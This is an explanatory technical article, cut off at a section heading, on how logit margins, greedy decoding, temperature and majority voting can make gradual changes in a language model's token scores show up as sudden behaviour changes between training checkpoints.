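# Logit margins and sudden changes in greedily decoded model behaviour

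## How token scores become a visible answer

A language model continues text one piece at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a numerical score, and a separate rule uses the scores to choose one. The simplest such rule, greedy decoding, always chooses the piece with the highest score. During training, two scores can therefore draw closer over thousands of steps without changing the answer, which then changes all at once when one score overtakes the other. A researcher who records only the answers will see a behaviour that is absent from one saved copy of the model and fully present in the next, but cannot tell whether the scores also jumped.

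### From text to scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why the same AI system behaves differently from run to run. The network condenses the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers). For each token in the vocabulary, it takes the dot product of this vector with the token's stored vector, then adds a constant specific to that token to get its raw score, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative, and they need not add up to any fixed total.

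The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

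Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 10 to all four would leave every probability where it was, because the extra factor appears above and below the line and cancels. The same cancellation gives a simple relation between any two tokens:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j$$

"All" leads "the" by 0.3, so it is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely. The difference is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and a lead of one nat makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. If only two tokens are in contention, the difference is also the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it does not. Statisticians use the word "logit" for the log-odds, but in work on neural networks it usually means the raw score.

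### From scores to text

Decoding is the step that picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, compare sampling to a weighted lottery. With either method, the decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. In Keeling and Street's example, the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?" may yield "David", and the prompt with "David" appended may then yield "Fincher".

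Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the tokens with the highest logits. The decoder divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before it applies softmax, so a temperature below 1 widens the differences between logits and a temperature above 1 shrinks them. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at temperature 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, only how likely it is. As $T$ approaches zero, that token's probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero". At exactly zero, the formula would require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal note that software usually treats this setting as a special case, and if two tokens tie exactly, it typically picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary.

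Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the logits. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Developers first train a model on very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Along the way they save copies of the weights, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls checkpoints. Researchers who study how behaviour changes during training compare successive checkpoints.

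### The logit margin

A single token can decide which of two answers a model gives. Jurafsky and Martin describe a prompt for classifying reviews that offers the choices (P) for positive and (N) for negative and ends on an open parenthesis, which makes P or N the very likely next token. The deciding token can also be an action. Hydari and Iqbal imagine a customer-support agent whose candidate next tokens include looking up an order, escalating the case and denying the request.

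The logit margin of a token $a$ is its logit minus the logit of its strongest competitor at the same position:

$$m_a = z_a - \max_{j \neq a} z_j$$

The choice of $a$ stays fixed throughout training, whether or not $a$ has the highest score. A margin crossing is the point in training at which the margin changes sign.

Other work uses similar names for slightly different quantities. *MARS* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, defines the logit margin as the highest logit minus the second highest, whichever tokens those are. This margin can shrink to zero and grow again but never turns negative, so it doesn't show which answer is ahead. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) tracks the "logit gap" between a correct word and one near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". This gap can change sign, but when it is positive, greedy decoding picks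 the correct word only if no third word has a higher logit.

For one prompt and one deciding token, greedy output is a step function of the margin:

$$\text{greedy output} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } m_a > 0 \\ \text{the strongest competitor} & \text{if } m_a < 0 \end{cases}$$

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) points out that, by definition, a fixed reference token is kept exactly when its margin is positive, apart from ties, so a plot in which the two agree is a consistency check and not independent evidence about mechanism. Evidence of gradual change has to come from the size of the margin at successive checkpoints.

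*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that a disturbance of the logits changes the greedy token if and only if some competitor's logit gains more on the original top token's than it trailed by. Even a tiny disturbance can therefore change the output if a competitor was close behind, while a large one that raises the top token and its competitors equally has no effect. Close competitors are common. *MARS* reports that the ratio between the top two logits is between 0.9 and 1 at a substantial fraction of decoding steps.

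### Five checkpoints

Suppose a model can output only token A or token B as its answer, and its logit margin $m$ for A over B falls by 0.25 nats between consecutive checkpoints during fine-tuning. At temperature 1, the probability of sampling B is $1/(1+e^{m})$.

| Checkpoint | Margin of A over B (nats) | Greedy output | Sampled probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | A | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.65 | A | 0.34 |
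| 3 | 0.40 | A | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.15 | A | 0.46 |
| 5 | −0.10 | B | 0.52 |

The greedy column shows A at the first four checkpoints and B at the fifth, while the probability of B in the next column rises steadily, by 0.05 or 0.06 between checkpoints. If the margin also fell at a constant rate between checkpoints, it crossed zero three-fifths of the way from the fourth to the fifth, when nothing else notable happened to the model. At the fifth checkpoint, B leads by only a tenth of a nat, so a user sampling at temperature 1 would still get A nearly half the time. At the fourth, the same user would get B 46% of the time, although greedy decoding produces only A.

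We therefore can't infer from the jump alone how fast the scores moved. A second model might hold its margin at 0.90 for four checkpoints and then drop to −3.00. Its greedy outputs would be the same A, A, A, A, B, but the probability of sampling B would have risen from 0.29 to 0.95 in one interval. Scores can also change greatly without causing a jump. In a third model, the margin might fall from 5.00 to 0.10, raising the probability of B from under 0.01 to 0.48, and the greedy output would still be A.

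Scores may not always move smoothly, since neither softmax nor greedy decoding limits how far a logit can move in one training step. A high learning rate, an unusual batch or a reorganisation inside the network might each shift a margin by several nats between neighbouring checkpoints. Because greedy decoding is a step function of the margin, a smooth change in the margin is enough to change the answer suddenly, but finding out whether the change was smooth in a given training run requires measuring the margin. This argument covers one token of one prompt, and needs extending before it applies to whole replies or to averages over many prompts.

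### Why evaluators decode greedily

A readout is the rule that turns a model's scores into the result an evaluator records. One reason greedy decoding is a popular readout, even though it discards much of the information in those scores, is that it is repeatable. The same weights and prompt should give the same text every time, although *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that changes in how a server groups requests can still alter a greedy reply. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models greedily "to ensure reproducibility". *EVALOOOP* (2025), a test of robustness in programming, first compared greedy decoding with sampling across 13 models. The averages on its main measure were almost the same, 6.38 for greedy decoding and 6.37 for sampling, so it used greedy decoding for reproducibility. *A minimal probe of task modeling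 in language models* (2026) notes that when a task has exactly one correct answer, sampling adds variance but no information. That reasoning suits a comparison of finished models better than a study of training, where a researcher would want to know that a probability had drifted from 0.29 to 0.46.

Greedy decoding also takes less compute than repeated sampling. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models 240 arithmetic problems, using one greedy run per problem and twelve sampled runs, four at each of three temperatures. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that most evaluations relied on a single output per example, mainly because running large models is expensive.

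Greedy decoding is also partly a convention. Song and colleagues noted that evaluators preferred it in mathematics and coding to keep comparisons fair. Their results show that the decoding method can change both a model's score and its ranking. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% on the programming problems of HumanEval under greedy decoding but averaged 31.8% when sampled at temperature 1. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions from real users, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored slightly higher than the same Llama model under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lower under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

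Some evaluators don't follow the convention. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which measures whether models refuse unsafe requests, samples at temperature 0.7 because that is closer to ordinary use. A greedy rerun of six models gave much the same refusal results. Jurafsky and Martin say that people generally avoid greedy decoding in practice because it produces generic, repetitive text. The repetition can also lower accuracy in models that reason at length before answering. For one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports accuracy of 0.617 under greedy decoding and 0.733 at temperature 0.6, and attributes the difference to replies that loop or hit the length limit.

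There is also a statistical objection to greedy decoding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the researcher Miller's warning that moving a true/false test from temperature 1 to temperature 0 can raise the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and can shift its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4. Probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, and greedy decoding raises this to 1/4 by rounding each one to 0 or 1.

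Many commercial models no longer let users choose the decoding method. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* requested greedy decoding throughout, but 33 models rejected or ignored the setting. Claude Opus 5 accepts no temperature value, so *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had to evaluate it with the provider's default sampling. Researchers who train a model themselves, or who have its weights, can still choose how to decode each checkpoint and can read the logits directly.

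## How a steady margin produces a sudden change

### One token

Suppose that only two tokens, A and B, are in contention, and that A's logit margin over B is $m$. At temperature $T$, the probability of sampling A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

A margin of 0.4 nats gives A a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1, 0.98 at 0.1 and almost 1 at 0.01. A margin of −0.4 gives 0.40, 0.02 and almost 0. As the temperature falls towards zero, the curve of A's probability against the margin steepens around zero and approaches the step function of greedy decoding. The closer the margin is to zero, the lower the temperature has to be before sampling behaves like greedy decoding. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that, in a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, a token that leads by $m$ has a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ once $T \le m/(\ln(n-1)+\ln(1/\epsilon))$. With 100,000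 tokens and a target probability of 0.99, this guarantee holds below a temperature of about 0.025 for a lead of 0.4 nats, and below about 0.0006 for a lead of 0.01.

Differentiating the formula gives the slope of the curve, $P(A)(1-P(A))/T$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the version for a whole vocabulary, where the slope of each token's probability with respect to its own logit is also $p(1-p)$ at temperature 1. This product is largest when $p$ is one half, so at temperature 1 a change of one nat in the margin moves the probability by at most 0.25. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a limit of one half for whole vectors of logits, which is consistent with the 0.25 limit because raising A's logit by one nat while lowering B's by one moves the margin by two.

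Because of this limit, the probability of sampling A at temperature 1 changes gradually as the margin crosses zero. It rises from 10% at a margin of −2.20 to 90% at +2.20, a change of 4.39 nats. If a sampled probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95 in one training step, the log-odds must have moved by 2.94 nats in that step, so the scores themselves jumped. An arbitrarily small change in the margin, however, can change the greedy answer in one step.

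How long a margin takes to cross zero depends on how fast it drifts. A training step changes the weights only slightly, and the logits move roughly in proportion. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write the logit shift as the product of the learning rate, the prediction error and a kernel. The prediction error is the difference between the model's probabilities and the training targets, and the kernel is a matrix describing how far learning from one text moves the logits on another. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reach a similar first-order result for random weight changes, which act mainly through the logit shifts they cause.

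If the kernel and the prediction error barely change over a stretch of training, the margin drifts at a constant speed $v$:

$$m(t) = m_0 - vt, \qquad t^* = \frac{m_0}{v}$$

A margin that starts at 3 nats and falls by 0.01 nats per step crosses zero at step 300. The greedy answer changes to B in a single step at that crossing, while the probability of sampling B at temperature 1 rises from 10% at step 80 to 90% at step 520.

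Drift does not usually stay constant, because the prediction error shrinks as the model learns. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni derive an equation for the gap between a correct word and its near-synonym, in which the speed is

$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt} = \eta(1-G)\,[1-(p_g-p_c)] - \eta R$$

Here $\zeta$ is the gap, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_g$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities of the correct word and its competitor, and $R$ is the combined effect of all other tokens. $G$ measures how nearly parallel the two words' stored vectors are. A training step that raises the logit of "longing" also raises that of "yearning", so the gap between them grows slowly. When both probabilities are small and $R$ is negligible, the gap grows by $0.15\eta$ per step if $G$ is 0.85 and by $0.70\eta$ if $G$ is 0.30. The derivation scales every stored vector to unit length, whereas a real logit also depends on the vector's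 length, so the equation indicates the form of the drift but not its speed in a real model.

With only two tokens, the bracket in this equation reduces to twice the probability that the model still gives to the wrong one. For a margin $m$ of the old answer A, under training towards B, this gives $dm/dt = -k/(1+e^{-m})$, where the constant $k$ is the speed when B is still very unlikely. Integrating from $m_0$ down to zero gives the crossing time:

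$$t^* = \frac{m_0 + 1 - e^{-m_0}}{k}$$

Starting from 3 nats with $k = 0.01$, the margin crosses zero at step 395, about a third later than under constant drift. The greedy output changes abruptly at that step, even though the margin's fall has slowed to half of $k$.

A's margin is its lead over its closest competitor, so the margin can start to fall faster when a third token becomes that competitor. Suppose A leads B by 1 nat and C by 3 nats, and that the lead over B shrinks by 0.002 nats per step and the lead over C by 0.012. B is the runner-up until step 200, when both leads are 0.6 nats. C is the runner-up after that, so the margin falls six times as fast and crosses zero at step 250. Extrapolating from the first 200 steps would have put the crossing at step 500. When the runner-up changes, the margin's slope changes but its value does not jump. As long as each lead falls in a straight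 line, a new runner-up can only make the margin fall faster.

Training that pushes an unwanted token down, instead of pushing a wanted one up, also produces uneven drift. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which such training moves probability from unlikely tokens to those that are already likely. This happens because a single step applied directly to the logits lowers the unwanted token's logit and raises every other token's logit by $\eta$ times that token's probability. A token with probability 0.5 therefore gains $0.3\eta$ on a token with probability 0.2, and it gains more at the next step because its probability has grown.

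### Several tokens with one meaning

Evaluators usually care about a kind of answer, such as a refusal, that can begin in several ways. Suppose a model's first token is "I" with probability 0.30, "Sorry" with 0.25 and "Sure" with 0.35, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. If "I" and "Sorry" both lead to refusals, the total probability of a refusal is 0.55. Greedy decoding still opens with "Sure", because it picks the most probable single token.

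Two quantities describe this position, and they have different signs. The logit margin of "I" is $\ln(0.30/0.35)$, or −0.15 nats. The log-odds between sets of tokens compare totals, as Weng, He and colleagues (2026) do in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, a study of how safety-trained models produce refusals:

$$L = \ln \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r} - \ln \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of refusal openings and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of openings that comply. With "I" and "Sorry" in the first set and "Sure" in the second, $L$ is $\ln(0.55/0.35)$, or +0.45 nats. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, sets refusal tokens against the entire rest of the vocabulary. This would give $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or +0.20.

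The disagreement is limited because pooling a set of $k$ tokens can add at most $\ln k$ nats to the set's score, since the sum is at least as large as its largest member and at most $k$ times as large. If $L$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of refusal openings, the top refusal token must have a higher score than every token in $\mathcal{C}$. This threshold is 0.69 nats for two refusal openings and 2.30 for ten. In the example, $L$ is +0.45, so greedy decoding can go either way.

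The two quantities also respond differently to training. *FLIP* (2026) derives the gradient of the log-odds between two sets as a weighted average over each set's members, with softmax probabilities as the weights. In the example, "I" has a weight of 0.55 within the refusal set and "Sorry" has 0.45. Raising the logit of "Sorry" by 0.10 nats therefore raises $L$ by about 0.045 but does not change the margin of "I" over "Sure".

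Even when both refusal tokens gain on "Sure" together, their total probability overtakes it before either token does alone. At a gain of 0.01 nats per step, the total would have overtaken "Sure" about 45 steps before this point in training, but "I" would overtake it only about 15 steps after. During the roughly 60 steps between, sampled replies would open with a refusal token more often than with "Sure", while the greedy reply would still open with "Sure". A researcher comparing a plot of $L$ with greedy output would see the behaviour change late, at a step where $L$ shows no sudden change.

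Temperature can change which meaning is more likely, although it never changes which token is most likely. Among the three named tokens, refusal's share is 0.61 at temperature 1, 0.55 at 0.5, 0.39 at 0.2 and 0.20 at 0.1. As the temperature falls, probability concentrates on "Sure" and refusal's advantage from having two openings disappears.

Real models can be lopsided in the opposite direction. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing conversational systems, reports one model's average first-token probabilities on harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests, "I" had a probability of 0.95, since standard refusals begin with "I'm sorry". On harmless requests, the top token was "Here" at 0.26, because helpful answers begin in many ways. With probability spread this widely, a refusal token at 0.30 could still be the most likely token, and greedy decoding would then refuse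 a request that sampling mostly answered.

The first token also doesn't always show what a reply means, since "I" can begin "I'd be happy to help" as well as a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead multiplies the token probabilities along each refusal phrase on a fixed list and adds up the products. This distinguishes between different continuations of "I" but misses refusals that are not on the list. If the list contained both a phrase and a longer version of it, the sum would count some replies twice.

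### A whole reply

Greedy decoding reproduces a reply only if every token in it has a positive margin given the tokens before it. The smallest margin therefore determines how little drift can change the reply. If 199 of its 200 tokens lead by 5 nats and one leads by 0.05, a drift of just over 0.05 nats at that position will change the reply.

Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, analyses this dependence on the weakest step in models that can fill in a text's tokens in any order. For example, every token in one four-token reply has a probability of 0.8. In another, three tokens have 0.97 and the fourth has 0.45, with a single competitor at 0.55. Both replies have a total probability of 0.41, but greedy decoding produces the first and misses the second. Yao proves that, for a fixed total probability, the chance of recovering a reply is highest when every token is equally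 probable. The proof assumes small, independent random disturbances to the logits and one main competitor at each step. As the disturbances shrink to zero, the chance of choosing a token comes to jump from 0 to 1 where the token's probability passes one half.

Yao also tested whether uneven probabilities are associated with wrong answers in the model LLaDA-2.1-mini, using four benchmarks and four orders for filling in tokens. In all 16 combinations, correct replies had less variable log-probabilities than incorrect ones. The result fits the theory, but hard questions could cause both the unevenness and the errors.

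Once one token changes, the model computes every later margin from a different text. Suppose a shift of a hundredth of a nat puts "I" ahead of "Sure" at the first position, and the greedy reply continues with "can't help with that". In the previous checkpoint, these tokens may already have led by several nats after "I", but greedy decoding never reached them because it began with "Sure". A complete, fluent refusal can therefore appear from one checkpoint to the next although only one margin changed sign.

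Comparisons between number formats show how much a single changed token can alter the rest of a reply. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* ran the small model TinyLlama on 100 arithmetic word problems, once in each of two formats that round numbers slightly differently. The replies diverged on 59 problems, and on 24 of those they also differed in length, by up to 236 tokens. *Precision on Demand* (2026) fed a model the same text at high and low precision, so that no early change could affect later steps, and found different top tokens at 3.79% of 36,724 steps. The text came from 150 problems, or about 245 steps each. If changes occurred independently at each step, fewer than one reply in 10,000 would have none. Changes probably cluster at difficult points, so more replies than that would have none.

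An early crossing changes a behaviour rate only if the new opening leads to a reply that the evaluator scores differently. In the same comparison of number formats, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical programs for only 26.2% of a set of coding problems, yet 97.6% of the pairs gave the same test result. But on the arithmetic problems, changing the format switched the model's final answer between right and wrong in 19% of cases.

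Larger margins make small numerical differences less likely to change a reply. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies how to compress a text so that a model can regenerate it. Its basic method stops optimising as soon as each correct token scores slightly higher than the alternatives. Greedy decoding then reconstructed only about 68–70% of the material, because small numerical differences changed early tokens, which led to further errors. Requiring a margin above 1 nat gave perfect reconstruction for essentially every model.

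An early crossing has a much smaller effect under sampling. Suppose replies that open with "I" refuse 98% of the time, replies that open with "Sure" refuse 2% of the time, and there are no other openings. If the probability of "I" rises from 0.49 at one checkpoint to 0.51 at a later one, the refusal rate rises from 49.0% to 51.0%. Under greedy decoding, the first checkpoint would comply and the second would refuse.

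Huang and colleagues give a first-order formula for the change in a sampled behaviour rate. A small logit update at one position contributes the product of three terms: the probability of reaching the preceding text; the factor $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the reply will show the behaviour given that text; and how much the update favours tokens typical of replies with the behaviour over tokens typical of replies without it. The middle factor is 0.25 when $q$ is one half and about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01. If the other two terms are equal, an update therefore changes the rate about 25 times as fast halfway through a transition as near its start. The same factor explains much of the influence of early tokens. After an opening that leads to refusal 98% of the time, the factor is only 0.02, so later updates have little effect on the rate.

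In models that reason before they answer, the deciding token may come thousands of tokens into the output. Weng and colleagues measured, in six such models from the Qwen family, how much more strongly some internal layers pushed towards refusal on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This difference was small a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to a median of 16.8 nats at the start of the visible answer. The answer's margin depends on the text before it, including the reasoning, so a crossing anywhere in the reasoning can move that margin before the decoder reaches the answer.

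### A set of prompts

A benchmark averages over prompts that cross at different times. For each prompt, let $m$ be the margin of the old answer at the token that decides the behaviour, so that greedy decoding shows the new behaviour when $m$ is negative. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the greedy rate of the new behaviour is the share of the distribution below zero:

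$$\text{greedy rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the rate before and after the mean margin falls from +1 to −1 nat, together with the average rate under sampling at temperature 1, on the assumption that two tokens are in contention for each prompt.

| Spread of margins $s$ (nats) | Readout | Rate at $\mu = +1$ | Rate at $\mu = -1$ |
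|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Greedy decoding | 2% | 98% |
| 0.5 | Sampling | 28% | 72% |
| 3 | Greedy decoding | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | Sampling | 39% | 61% |

When the prompts have similar margins, greedy decoding and sampling give very different curves, because greedy decoding turns a moderate shift into an almost complete reversal. When the margins differ widely, the two curves are nearly the same. Each prompt's greedy answer still changes abruptly, but the changes are scattered through training, so averaging over prompts smooths them much as sampling would.

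The greedy rate goes from 10% to 90% as the mean margin moves by $2.56s$, where $s$ is the spread. That is 1.3 nats for a spread of 0.5 nats and 7.7 nats for a spread of 3 nats. With sampled decoding, the rate for a single prompt makes the same change over 4.39 nats. So when the spread exceeds about 1.7 nats, the greedy curve for a whole benchmark is more gradual than the sampled curve for one prompt.

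A sudden change across a benchmark therefore requires either similar margins or a large shift common to most prompts. Similar margins are plausible when a researcher generates all the prompts from one template, or when a fine-tuned model treats a class of requests alike, but they are less likely on a varied benchmark. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training models by reinforcement learning, reports that the gap between the top two tokens in mathematics and code is typically 1 to 3 nats. That figure covers all positions in a text, whereas the formula uses the spread across prompts at the deciding token, so it is only a rough guide to scale. By comparison, a spread of 0.5 would be narrow.

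A large shift common to all the margins produces a sharp rise in the greedy rate even when the margins vary widely across the set. With a spread of 3 nats, a fall in the mean margin from +5 to −5 raises the greedy rate from 5% to 95%. If the whole fall happened in one training step, the scores themselves jumped, and the rate under sampling would rise by much the same amount.

The rate depends on the spread of the margins as well as their mean. If the mean stays at +1 while the spread grows from 0.5 to 3, the greedy rate of the new behaviour rises from 2% to 37%. The shape of the distribution matters too. Suppose half the prompts have margins around +1 and the other half around +4, each group with a spread of 0.5, and all margins fall by 0.01 nats per step. The rate climbs to 50% around step 100, stays there for roughly 200 steps, and climbs to 100% around step 400. A researcher might mistake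 the two rises for separate events in training, even though the margins fell at a constant rate throughout.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) states the same principle for any score with a pass mark. The share of cases above the mark can change sharply while the distribution of scores shifts smoothly. Zhao also warns that when a benchmark mixes easy and hard items, worsening results on the easy items can hide improvement on the hard ones until the total suddenly starts to rise. Plotting the two groups separately removes that illusion, but removing a sudden change caused by the pass mark requires plotting the underlying scores.

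### Smooth paths in discrete steps

Training moves in steps, so a margin's path is a list of values $m_0, m_1, \dots, m_N$, and the usual mathematical meaning of continuity does not apply to it. A usable definition compares the largest single step with the whole change:

$$c = \frac{\max_t |m_{t+1}-m_t|}{|m_N-m_0|}$$

A margin path is smooth over a stated stretch of training if $c$ is small, meaning that no single step accounts for more than a small share of the change. The cut-off is a choice and should be reported with any claim of smoothness. Multiplying $c$ by the number of steps, $N$, gives the ratio of the largest step to the average step, which is 1 for an even path and $N$ for a path that changes in only one step. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni use a ratio of this kind to describe how concentrated their trajectories are. If a margin wanders back and forth, its net change may be close to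 zero, which makes $c$ uninformative. The sum of the absolute changes is then a better denominator.

The result depends on which quantity the researcher puts into the formula. For example, the margin between two candidate tokens might fall from +6 to −6 nats in 1,200 equal steps.

| Quantity tracked | Total change | Largest change in one step | Largest step ÷ average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of the old answer | 12 nats | 0.01 nats | 1 |
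| Sampled probability of the new answer, temperature 1 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 3 |
| Greedy rate of the new answer | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |

The probability row shows that softmax concentrates change even when the margin moves evenly, so a ratio of 3 in a plot of probabilities does not indicate a jump in the scores. The ratio in the greedy row would be 1,200 for any margin that crossed zero exactly once in the 1,200 steps, however evenly it moved.

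Sparse checkpoints don't show the largest change in the margin at a single step, which the definition depends on. Suppose a researcher saves the model every 100 steps and finds that the margin has fallen by 1 nat in each interval. It may have fallen by 0.01 nats at every step, or stayed constant for 99 steps and fallen by the full nat at the hundredth. If the margin never reversed within an interval of $k$ steps, the checkpoints show only that the largest single-step change is between $1/k$ of the interval's change and all of it. If it did reverse, the upper limit no longer holds, because the margin can change sharply and recover between two saves.

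If the margin never reversed over the full 1,200 steps, twelve such intervals limit the change in any single step to one-twelfth of the total. This rules out a single jump of 12 nats, but not a jump of 1 nat at the crossing, which would take the sampled probability from 0.38 to 0.62 in one step. Closer checkpoints around the crossing are needed to tell whether such a jump occurred.

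## Majority votes as a second threshold

Sampling avoids the threshold that greedy decoding applies to every token, but evaluators often reintroduce one by voting. They sample several replies to the same prompt, extract the final answer from each and report the most frequent one. This is usually called a majority vote, even when the winner has less than half the votes. Because evaluators report only the winner and not its margin, a small change in the frequencies can change the reported answer.

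### Two possible answers

Suppose each sampled reply gives the new answer with probability $p$ and the old answer otherwise, independently of the other replies. With an odd number of replies $n$, a tie is impossible, and the new answer wins the vote with probability

$$V_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This is the chance that more than half of $n$ tosses of a biased coin come up heads. When the sum is differentiated, neighbouring terms cancel and leave

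$$V_n'(p) = n \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2} \left[p(1-p)\right]^{(n-1)/2}$$

The slope is steepest at $p = 1/2$, where it is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, so quadrupling the number of votes doubles it. The table shows the effect of raising the new answer's per-sample rate from 0.45 to 0.55. The last column gives the change in logit margin needed to raise the new answer's chance of winning from 10% to 90%, assuming a single token decides the answer and the evaluator samples at temperature 1.

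| Votes | New answer wins at $p=0.45$ | New answer wins at $p=0.55$ | Slope at one half | Margin change for 10% to 90% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 1 | 4.39 |
| 11 | 37% | 63% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | 8.0 | 0.51 |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 25 | 0.16 |

In the earlier example of constant drift, where the margin crossed zero at step 300, the probability of sampling the new answer took 440 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. The probability that a majority vote returns the new answer rises by the same amount in about 50 steps with 101 samples and about 16 steps with 1,001, while greedy output changes in one step. A researcher with checkpoints at steps 250 and 350 would see the new answer in 38% of single samples at the first checkpoint and 62% at the second. A vote of 101 samples would return it less than 1% of the time at the first and more than 99% of the time at the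 second.

Unlike the greedy threshold, the majority-vote threshold has a steepness that depends on the number of votes, which the evaluator chooses. Taking more votes sharpens the jump between the same two checkpoints. The result of a vote also remains random near the crossing, so two evaluations of one checkpoint can give different answers.

### More than two answers

When replies can end in many different answers, the reliability of the vote depends on the vote margin, which is the probability of the most likely final answer minus that of the second most likely. For $K$ independent samples, $M$ possible answers and a vote margin $\gamma$, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* proves that

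$$P(\text{the vote returns the most likely answer}) \ge 1-(M-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

The proof compares the leading answer with one competitor at a time. Each sample changes the leader's lead over that competitor by 1, 0 or −1, and the average change is at least $\gamma$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms is likely to stray from its mean, then bounds the chance of losing the lead by $e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. Summing this bound over the $M-1$ competitors gives the result.

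The number of votes needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$. With five possible answers, the bound guarantees 95% reliability from 877 votes at a vote margin of 0.10 and from about 21,900 votes at a margin of 0.02. The bound is conservative. For two answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it gives a probability of at most 60% that a 101-vote majority misses the leading answer, whereas the exact probability is 16%.

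The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has far less than half of them. Suppose that during training answer A falls from 32% to 28% of samples, answer B rises from 28% to 32%, and the remaining 40% are scattered over dozens of other answers. A vote over 1,001 samples returns B about 5% of the time before the change and about 95% of the time after it.

Like the gap between the top two logits, the vote margin is never negative, so a plot of it doesn't show which answer leads. To find the crossing, a researcher needs a signed margin, which is the probability of one named answer minus that of its strongest competitor. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) uses the signed margin of the correct answer, with the sign reversed, to measure a question's difficulty.

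The vote can also change while accuracy per sample stays the same. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that labels of right and wrong generally don't determine a vote's accuracy, because the outcome depends on which replies agree. If 30% of samples are right and the other 70% are spread evenly over 35 wrong answers, the right answer wins easily. If, after more training, 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, the right answer loses, even though 30% of samples still give it.

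Reasoning before answering seems to concentrate wrong answers on fewer alternatives. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On questions without a fixed list of answers, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it.

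### When a vote agrees with greedy decoding

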